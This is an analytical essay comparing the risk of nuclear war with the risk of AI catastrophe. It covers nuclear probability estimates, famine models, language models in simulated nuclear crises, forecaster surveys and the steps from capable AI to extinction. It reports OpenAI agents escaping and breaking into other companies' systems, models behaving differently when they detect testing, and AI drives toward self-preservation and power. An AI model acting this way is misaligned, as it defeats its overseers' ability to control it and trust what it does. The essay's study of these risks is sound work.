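In early 2026 Mazarr called MAIM "compelling" but suggested that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI research, and disperse and protect its data centres. Each would also keep the ability to retaliate, so that neither could expect to gain from striking first. In April, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommended making the American AI industry more resilient, and also preparing US defences against AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however quickly AI develops,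 without trying to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. A country might lead in cyberattacks, for example, but still need years to turn scientific discoveries into weapons. Its rival would have time to adapt and less reason to panic. Mazarr thought neither Washington nor Beijing was behaving as if a decisive moment were near. The more immediate danger was a series of smaller incidents, possibly within months, in which criminals misused AI or developers lost control of it. The escape of OpenAI's agents later that year was one such incident.

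Mazarr admits that leaders might act on their fears even if AI progress is gradual. In that case, the two strategies conflict. Mazarr would protect data centres so that nobody could hope to destroy them, but Hendrycks and colleagues would leave them exposed, because a rival that expects a sudden leap in AI might attack before the protection is complete.

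## How likely and how deadly nuclear war is

Any threat to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project carries some risk of nuclear war, and so does an AI race between nuclear powers. To weigh that risk against extinction from AI, a government would need to know how likely nuclear war is and how many people it would kill. Analysts estimate the yearly chance of a war from the record of past years, by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that might lead from a false alarm to a launch, or by asking experts.

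### Eighty years without a nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of a nuclear war is the same every year, p, then the chance of getting through eighty years without one is (1 − p)⁸⁰.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of eighty quiet years | Chance of at least one war in the next fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 45% | 39% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 85% |
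| 10% | 0.02% | 99.5% |

A yearly chance of nuclear war of 4 per cent or more is hard to believe, because eighty years without one would then have taken a lot of luck. But the record is only weak evidence for choosing between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Eighty years without nuclear war are about twice as likely at the lower figure, so someone who first thought the two equally plausible should now favour the lower by only two to one. Over the next fifty years, a yearly chance of 1 per cent means a 39 per cent chance of war, while 0.1 per cent means a 5 per cent chance. The record is also consistent with a yearly chance of one in a million.

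The chance of nuclear war has surely varied, since 1962 was more dangerous than 1995. The years without a nuclear war are weakest as evidence about the worst wars, because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to look back on the record.

### Near misses

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that an American attack would begin with only five and knew that the system was new, so he reported no attack. Sunlight passing through clouds had caused the alarm, as Messmer recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025).

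An analyst can turn such incidents into a yearly probability by multiplying the rate of serious false alarms by the chance that each later safeguard fails. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years, duty officers report one in ten of these alarms as a real attack, and leaders respond to one in ten of those reports by launching. The yearly chance of war by this route is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If officers and leaders each err three times in ten instead of one, the chance is 0.9 per cent.

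History gives some idea of how often alarms occur, but almost none of how often the safeguards would fail. Petrov's case could mean that one sceptical officer prevented a war, or that the system worked because it had a person in it. Messmer writes that Petrov saved the world, which assumes that Soviet leaders would have believed the alarm and fired. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on what people could eat after a full-scale nuclear war, reports that two quantitative models put the chance of such a war at about 1 per cent a year. Such models show which safeguards matter most, but their estimates of the total risk depend on guesses about human behaviour.

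### What experts and forecasters expect

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of expert opinion on nuclear risk (Williams, Karger et al., *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 2024). The researchers defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years, and asked 41 superforecasters and 110 specialists how likely one was by 2045. The specialists needed at least five years' relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires, one about the causes of a catastrophe and one about policies to prevent it.

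The median specialist gave a 5 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 1 per cent, and a sample of 401 members of the American public 10 per cent. Spread evenly over twenty-one years, the specialists' figure is about 0.25 per cent a year and the superforecasters' about 0.05 per cent. The middle half of the specialists gave estimates from 1 to 18.5 per cent, or about 0.05 to 1 per cent a year.

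The two groups' medians differed by a factor of five. For extinction from AI, the gap in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a factor of about eight. The questions were different, but on this measure the nuclear estimates are only slightly firmer than the AI ones.

The participants' forecasting skill is also hard to check. Most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within six months. In a 2005 survey, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but that doesn't show the estimate was wrong, because it implied an 80 per cent chance of no attack. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons. Some of those questions could not be fully resolved until 2022.

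The survey is more useful for showing what the participants feared. They thought war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly over that and four other rivalries, including the one between China and the United States. The median specialist gave a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would more than double the risk of catastrophe. Some analysts expect advanced AI to make missile submarines easier to detect, but assuming easier detection did not change the median forecast. That is some evidence against the fear that AI will undermine deterrence, unless the participants imagined much less effective tracking than those analysts expect.

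Williams and colleagues also asked the specialists about six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis and reviews of the safeguards against accidental launch. The median specialist thought all six together would halve the risk. But the specialists gave the network and the reviews each only a 15 per cent chance of being adopted within three years.

Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, so hardly anyone who judged the danger over Taiwan lived near the island.

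### Deaths from blast and famine

Nuclear bombs kill first by blast, heat and radiation, but the fires they start in cities could kill many more people later. If the fires are intense enough, they carry soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. Sunlight heats the soot, which rises higher and can block some of the sun's light for years. Crops then fail even in countries far from the war.

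*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, cites a 2022 famine model that combines simulations of climate, crops and fisheries. The model assumes that the following numbers of bombs hit urban targets. A 15-kiloton bomb is about as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

| War | Bombs | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
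| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies, Russia and China | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the calories from the world's main crops fall by about 90 per cent within three or four years. Famine then kills nearly fifteen times as many people as the bombs.

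Those deaths depend partly on what governments and farmers do. The figures in the table assume that international food trade stops, people eat all their stored food in the first year, half the grain normally fed to livestock goes to people instead, and farmers do not switch to hardier crops. If people ate all the livestock grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Few would expect such cooperation after a nuclear war, but the estimate of 2.5 billion deaths depends on its absence. However, the model leaves out radioactive contamination and wrecked infrastructure, which would make things worse in the countries at war.

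### The dispute over soot

Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. Two estimates of the soot that each kiloton exploded over a city would send up, based on the work of rival groups, differ by a factor of nearly seventy.

Scientists disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the climate, and their views largely follow where they work, according to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. Those at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the American nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. In the 1980s, the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker's own harvests. Edward Teller of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory replied that there were too many uncertainties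 to know whether it would.

Ross argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy in which a first strike remains possible. That is a good reason for others to check the laboratories' models, but it isn't evidence about how cities would burn in a nuclear war. Ross acknowledges that the scientists who warned of nuclear winter weren't politically neutral either.

Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere and rose further as sunlight heated it, as the severe models predict. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, and a modern city of concrete and steel may burn quite differently from a forest.

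Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee set out four scenarios for researchers to model, using 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. The largest is less than half the size of the largest in the famine model, partly because the committee assumed a country would fire only about half its stockpile. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded fallout.

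The National Academies committee found uncertainty at every step of estimating a nuclear war's effects. Nobody knows well how much fuel a modern city contains, how rubble burns, or how much rising soot the rain would wash out. The committee concluded that these uncertainties compound, so nobody can precisely predict the consequences of any particular war. It recommends running different models on the same scenarios to find where the results diverge. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

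The dispute affects the case for striking an AI project. In the earlier example, the project had a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, or 800 million deaths on average, and a nuclear war was assumed to kill four billion people. If the war killed only the 360 million people listed in the table as direct deaths, a strike that removed the danger would save lives on average even if it were certain to start the war. If famine killed another five billion, the strike would save lives on average only if the chance of war were below about 15 per cent. People may therefore disagree about striking because they disagree about how much famine the soot from a nuclear war would cause.

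### Collapse and extinction

Even in the famine model's worst case, more than a billion people survive. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

The survivors might still lose the institutions and industries that support modern life, and this stage is the hardest to estimate. Famine and the end of trade would also affect cities that no bomb had hit, so the area destroyed is a poor guide to how far a collapse would spread. This weakens one argument against a worldwide collapse, which is that a Russian first strike could destroy at most about 65,000 square kilometres, or some 3 per cent of the world's urban area. The National Academies count the response of societies, on which any recovery would depend, among the least certain factors in what would follow a nuclear war.

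A very low estimate from 2024 puts the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at about six in a trillion per year. It starts with a 1.3 per cent yearly chance that someone explodes a nuclear weapon in war, based on forecasts from Metaculus. It multiplies this by a 4.2 per cent chance that such a war would leave the world short of food and a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage would kill everyone, which gives about 5.5 in ten billion. Averaging that result with a far smaller figure extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars makes the final estimate about ninety times lower.

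The last two choices largely determine the estimate, and both are doubtful. The one-in-a-million figure comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, so it is roughly the chance that a species dies out in an ordinary year. It is odd to give humanity the same chance in the worst famine in history. The climate scientist Luke Oman guessed that the risk of human extinction from 150 million tonnes of soot would be between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. Relying on past wars is doubtful because none of them involved a weapon that could darken the sky.

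With Oman's higher guess and without the averaging, the yearly chance of extinction rises more than nine-thousandfold, to about one in 18 million. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also put the chance of nuclear extinction much higher than the low estimate. But one in 18 million a year is still only about one in 360,000 over fifty years. The case for fearing nuclear war rests much more on the hundreds of millions or billions of people it might kill than on the chance that it would kill everyone.

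### Language models in simulated crises

AI could change these odds even if nobody builds a superintelligence. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. It then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

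At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. In two of those, the model had chosen a less extreme move, and the simulation's random accidents escalated it to all-out war. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

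These games had winners and losers, and the instructions encouraged boldness. Some players were told that their opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders was written as a risk-taker. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and adds that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions".

Models showed much more restraint in a larger test. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise real countries in scenarios written by experts. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

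Part of the gap between the two results comes from how the researchers counted. Payne counted whole games, each with about 31 choices made by two players over about sixteen turns. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being to use nuclear weapons, nearly half the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the deadlines, the opponents' escalation and the aim of winning.

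The models' advice was also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave only one side nuclear weapons and found that some models recommended using them far less often in Japanese than in English. Nobody put Jensen and colleagues' questions to human officials, so their results cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than people would be.

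In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract games offer little insight into real escalation. Keay's own simulations used more realistic scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually began when one side faced defeat in the region, and it usually stayed limited and ended in stalemate or bargaining. But Keay's simulations, like Payne's, use language models, so neither set is a record of how leaders behave.

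### Whether human leaders will still decide

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) replies that no leader would hand over the most important decision of their life to AI. American law calls for a human in the loop, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have made some commitment to human control.

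This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will launch the missiles, but a weaker one to the fear that a person will launch them on a machine's advice. Petrov could doubt the warning system partly because he knew how new it was. Messmer points out that officers may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a neural network, whose reasoning is hard to reconstruct. Messmer adds that developers have little data from real nuclear crises to train one on. But AI could also give leaders more time to think by analysing sensor data faster.

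AI Frontiers also argues that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war. A race creates insecurity, and deepfakes and faulty analysis may mislead leaders. AI also helps guide manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide how to respond, instead of fifteen to thirty. None of these dangers requires superintelligence or a machine that makes the final choice.

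### Arms control and tension in 2026

The world has about 12,500 nuclear warheads, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. But the agreements that helped reduce the number are failing. *Extinction of the human species* cites the failure to renew treaties such as New START, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons. In autumn 2025 Ross wrote that nearly all nuclear states were modernising or expanding their forces. In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues described arms control as unravelling while nuclear states modernised their arsenals and threats became a regular means of coercion.

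Early in 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. After the Cuban missile crisis, the clock stood at twelve minutes to midnight, so it is better read as a warning than as a measure of probability.

The United States also went to war with Iran in 2026, during which it nearly boarded the Chinese ship. In 2024, the median specialist in Williams and colleagues' survey gave a 10 per cent chance that fighting between China and the United States would kill more than 500 people in a single year by 2030. The median specialist also thought that such fighting would nearly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

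## How likely AI catastrophe is and what evidence there is by late 2026

Analysts estimating the risk of nuclear war can start from a record of eighty years without one. AI has no comparable record, so nearly every published probability of extinction from AI is someone's judgment. The best place to start is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, because the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, asked about AI and nuclear war in the same terms.

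### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting and debate among 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

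Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. The table gives each group's median probability for the period up to 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
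| Catastrophe caused by nuclear war | 8% | 4% |

The superforecasters' and specialists' estimates of extinction risk differed seven- or eightfold for both AI and nuclear war, but both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the specialists thought AI was more likely to do so. A government worried mainly about extinction would therefore put AI first on either group's estimates, but the priority of a government worried about losing a tenth of humanity would depend on which group it believed.

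In the specialists' column, AI specialists gave the AI figures and nuclear specialists gave the nuclear ones, and one profession may be more pessimistic than the other. The superforecasters answered both sets of questions, so their figures avoid this problem.

The organisers had hoped that specialists and superforecasters would argue their way to a shared answer, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the two groups still disagreed. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with people who disagreed even more. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned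 group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

Much of the dispute between the sceptics and the concerned was about how soon AI could cause a catastrophe. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically useful mental work. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also fairly close. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the concerned gave 40 per cent.

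Participants also looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by an independent evaluator that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The tournament included only a few dozen AI specialists. Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed far more people, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 survey included 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 gave a probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

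The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If every such outcome killed all eight billion people, the median would imply 400 million expected deaths and the mean about 1.3 billion. But the question also covers futures in which people survive but are disempowered, and it sets no deadline, so the 5 per cent figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction this century.

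Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking researchers for the probability of such an outcome encourages alarming answers. Grace and colleagues put the question in several ways in their survey, which allows a partial check. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. That difference is small compared with the 600,000-fold gap that rewording produced among the public. Wording mattered much more when researchers were asked for dates. They gave an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of every occupation being fully automatable at 2116, though the two questions are nearly the same.

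About two-thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before the speakers began. People who attend such an event are unlikely to represent any wider group, and the organisers had also added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development to the question. Even so, a figure like this can easily be cited as what informed people think.

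Experts' views on AI risk differ partly with how familiar they are with AI safety ideas. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, most of them academic AI researchers. They fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees future AI as an agent people may not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources would help AI systems achieve very different goals. The respondents who were least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas.

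Field suggests that explaining the subject better would therefore help. That may be true, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about it, so the worry may come before the knowledge. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from the fellowship that hosted the study. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

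Researchers agree more about where the danger would start. Of 25 leading researchers interviewed in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about how soon it would happen and whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates from inside the companies

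The figures that attracted attention in 2026 came from people who build these systems. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list several from September. Evan Hubinger estimated more than 10 per cent over the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave at least 10 per cent and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

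Converting these numbers to yearly rates is more useful than averaging them, because they cover different periods and Williams's depends on a condition. Hubinger's estimate is at least 1 per cent a year, about four times the median nuclear specialist's yearly estimate for a war that kills ten million people. Williams's is about a one-in-three chance each year. If three years pass without regulation or a slowdown and people are still alive, Williams's estimate will look much too high, although only survivors could check it.

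These people have seen models that the public has not, which is a good reason to listen to them. But the most alarmed employees are also the most likely to speak to reporters, and none of the four numbers came with a calculation that outsiders could check. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, chose not to give a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

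Broader groups of researchers have also become more concerned. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes a "real risk" that AI abilities will outrun people's power to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the most advanced development. Wanting to slow down doesn't show how likely someone thinks catastrophe is, since a person who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could reasonably want that, and so could a person who worried only about jobs.

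### How well forecasters have predicted AI

If superforecasters have been badly wrong about AI, their low estimates of extinction risk may be unreliable. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public expected the least progress, AI experts expected more but still too little, and the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much.

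Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 94 per cent by September. The median researcher in the December 2024 round of Grace's survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

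The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has scored it too. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the superforecasters with the specialists on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the specialists 24.6 per cent. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent.

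Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median in a survey of forecasts for 2025 was almost exactly right about FrontierMath (40 per cent, against a result of 40.7) and badly wrong only about a hacking test. Those forecasters were predicting only about a year ahead, which is much easier than predicting to 2100. A few people expected too much progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in their own rapid-takeoff scenario, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent. Todd adds that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now.

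The superforecasters were wrong about the speed of AI, which could weaken the case for their 0.38 per cent estimate of extinction risk. One way to judge by how much is to compare the probabilities that they and the specialists gave to what happened. The results favour the specialists' view by about 2.5 to 1 if the four tests count as a single piece of evidence, and by about 65 to 1 if they count as four independent pieces. The lower figure is probably nearer the truth, because all four tests largely measured the same thing, the rapid improvement of language models. Both ratios concern how fast AI would improve, and the specialists could be right about that and wrong about extinction.

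The second tournament suggests that evidence of AI progress may do little to change sceptics' estimates of the risk. Its sceptics already gave powerful AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, so making that a certainty would raise their estimate of an existential catastrophe only from 0.12 to about 0.13 per cent. They gave a low figure because they were confident that people would cope, and a high score in a mathematics competition is little evidence of whether people would.

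But the speed of progress could undermine that confidence in another way. Someone who expected powerful AI in 2080 could also expect fifty years of work on making it safe. If it comes in 2030, that work may not be finished, so the chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists should go up. A sceptic who now expects powerful AI sooner but hasn't raised their estimate of that chance should explain why. Nobody knows how much safety work is enough, so how far to raise the estimate is a matter of judgment.

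Overall forecasting accuracy doesn't show whose extinction estimates to trust. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and individual accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of extinction. The comparison mostly tests general skill, because the questions ranged from nuclear weapons to the price of hydrogen, where participants expected too much progress. Few people beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, and that rule can't be applied to extinction because there is no trend to extend.

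More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the specialists 9 per cent.

### What language models answer

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how far that skill carries over to unusual questions, so AI forecasters may not overcome the limits of human ones.

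In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers Grace's question about extinction or disempowerment (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Nine-tenths of the human researchers who had answered the same question gave figures between 0 and 70 per cent. The models chose loss of control as the most likely cause in 88 per cent of answers, ahead of competition between developers, accidents inside organisations and deliberate misuse.

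The agreement between the 241 models is weak evidence about the risk. They learned from much the same text, which probably included Grace's question and its published results, so their answers probably add little to that survey. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18 per cent of their explanations. Developers also shape their models' answers about AI. Kauk used a single English prompt and warns that a model's output is not a belief.

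Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, typically 7 per cent for the cheapest and about 13 per cent for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same best guess but a higher maximum. This could mean that more capable models assess the danger more accurately, or only that they were trained on more writing by people worried about it. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, which counts against the first explanation. Kauk suggests testing it by training models without the published estimates.

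### The steps from capable AI to extinction

None of these numbers shows which parts of the argument have evidence behind them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step on a path to extinction does not automatically support the whole path. The loss-of-control path has four main steps: developers build very capable systems, the systems have goals that conflict with what people want, people fail to contain them, and everyone dies.

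The step to **very capable systems** had little direct evidence behind it in 2022 and has a great deal now. AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. The computer scientist Dawn Song, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, says that evaluations show AI agents finding and exploiting real weaknesses in software. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a year of rapid gains in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research.

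Superintelligence is still an extrapolation from these results. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which is not the same as having done it. AI systems have improved algorithms, and even versions of themselves, under human direction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cautions that such results do not by themselves demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration.

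The evidence that AI systems have conflicting goals is real but ambiguous. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, which nobody at OpenAI wanted. Such an incident shows that a model can do serious harm against its developer's wishes, but not what it would do with far more power or whether it has any lasting goal. A system can cause this kind of harm while persistently pursuing the task it was given.

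The claim that advanced AI systems would generally seek power is still theoretical. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that instrumental convergence could happen, but they deny that every capable AI must seek power or resist being shut down, because that depends on the system and the limits placed on it. Experts are split. In Field's survey, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Good behaviour in tests can't settle the question, since models often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently.

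**Failure to contain agents.** The same incident is direct evidence that a leading developer can temporarily lose control of its agents and misjudge how bad the damage is. It resembles the kind of event that the 2023 participants thought would be most informative, though they expected it to change their estimates very little.

Containment will get harder if AI improves faster than the means of controlling it. Sienicki and Sienicki write this as a gap, G = C(AI) − C(control), where C(AI) is what AI systems can do and C(control) is people's combined ability to evaluate, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can measure the gap. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that control could still be sufficient even if the gap widens. An embarrassing incident may also lead companies and governments to spend more on security. The claim that control is falling behind is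 plausible, and many people inside AI companies believe it, but it is a judgment about relative rates of progress that nobody can measure.

**Extinction.** No direct evidence supports this step. People live on every continent in very different conditions, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. Christiano expects humanity to lose control permanently if developers build superintelligence without better alignment, but says only that "most people could die".

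Those who expect extinction answer that past disasters are a poor guide because famine and disease do not plan. The soot from a nuclear war eventually falls out of the sky, whereas a hostile or indifferent superintelligence could keep acting against the survivors, or keep changing the planet until nobody could live on it. This is a sound reason not to take comfort from humanity's record of survival, but it assumes a system that can run power stations, mines and factories without people, and no one has built anything like that.

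Permanent disempowerment would need fewer steps. Governments and companies could hand over more and more decisions to AI until people could no longer realistically take them back. This could happen without an attack or a single dramatic failure. It would meet the definition of an existential risk even if everyone lived comfortably, but preventing it would be a much weaker justification for a war that killed billions of people.

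## What strikes on AI facilities would achieve and what they would risk

A government that accepted even the highest estimates of AI risk would still need to know whether bombing a rival's data centre would reduce that risk. No government has openly attacked an AI project to stop it. The closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, which governments have debated since the 1940s, and from the drones that hit data centres in two wars in 2026.

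### Strikes the United States decided against

In the late 1940s some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a nuclear arsenal. They knew little about how close it was to having a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but Soviet scientists tested one the following month. An American military study that year estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by themselves make it surrender. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

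Under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow about helping, but Soviet leaders showed no interest. State Department planners argued in 1964 that a strike would only delay China's program, and that a few Chinese bombs would not be dangerous enough to justify the risks of attacking. That August, American intelligence thought a Chinese test unlikely before the end of the year, but China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. The bomb contained enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium.

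The United States learned to live with both arsenals because it could deter the governments that controlled them. Yudkowsky would reply that nobody could deter a superintelligence that way. But the intelligence failures matter whatever one thinks of AI, because in both cases an American attacker would have been wrong about how much time was left, and in China's case also about where the bomb material came from.

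### Iraq, Syria and Iran

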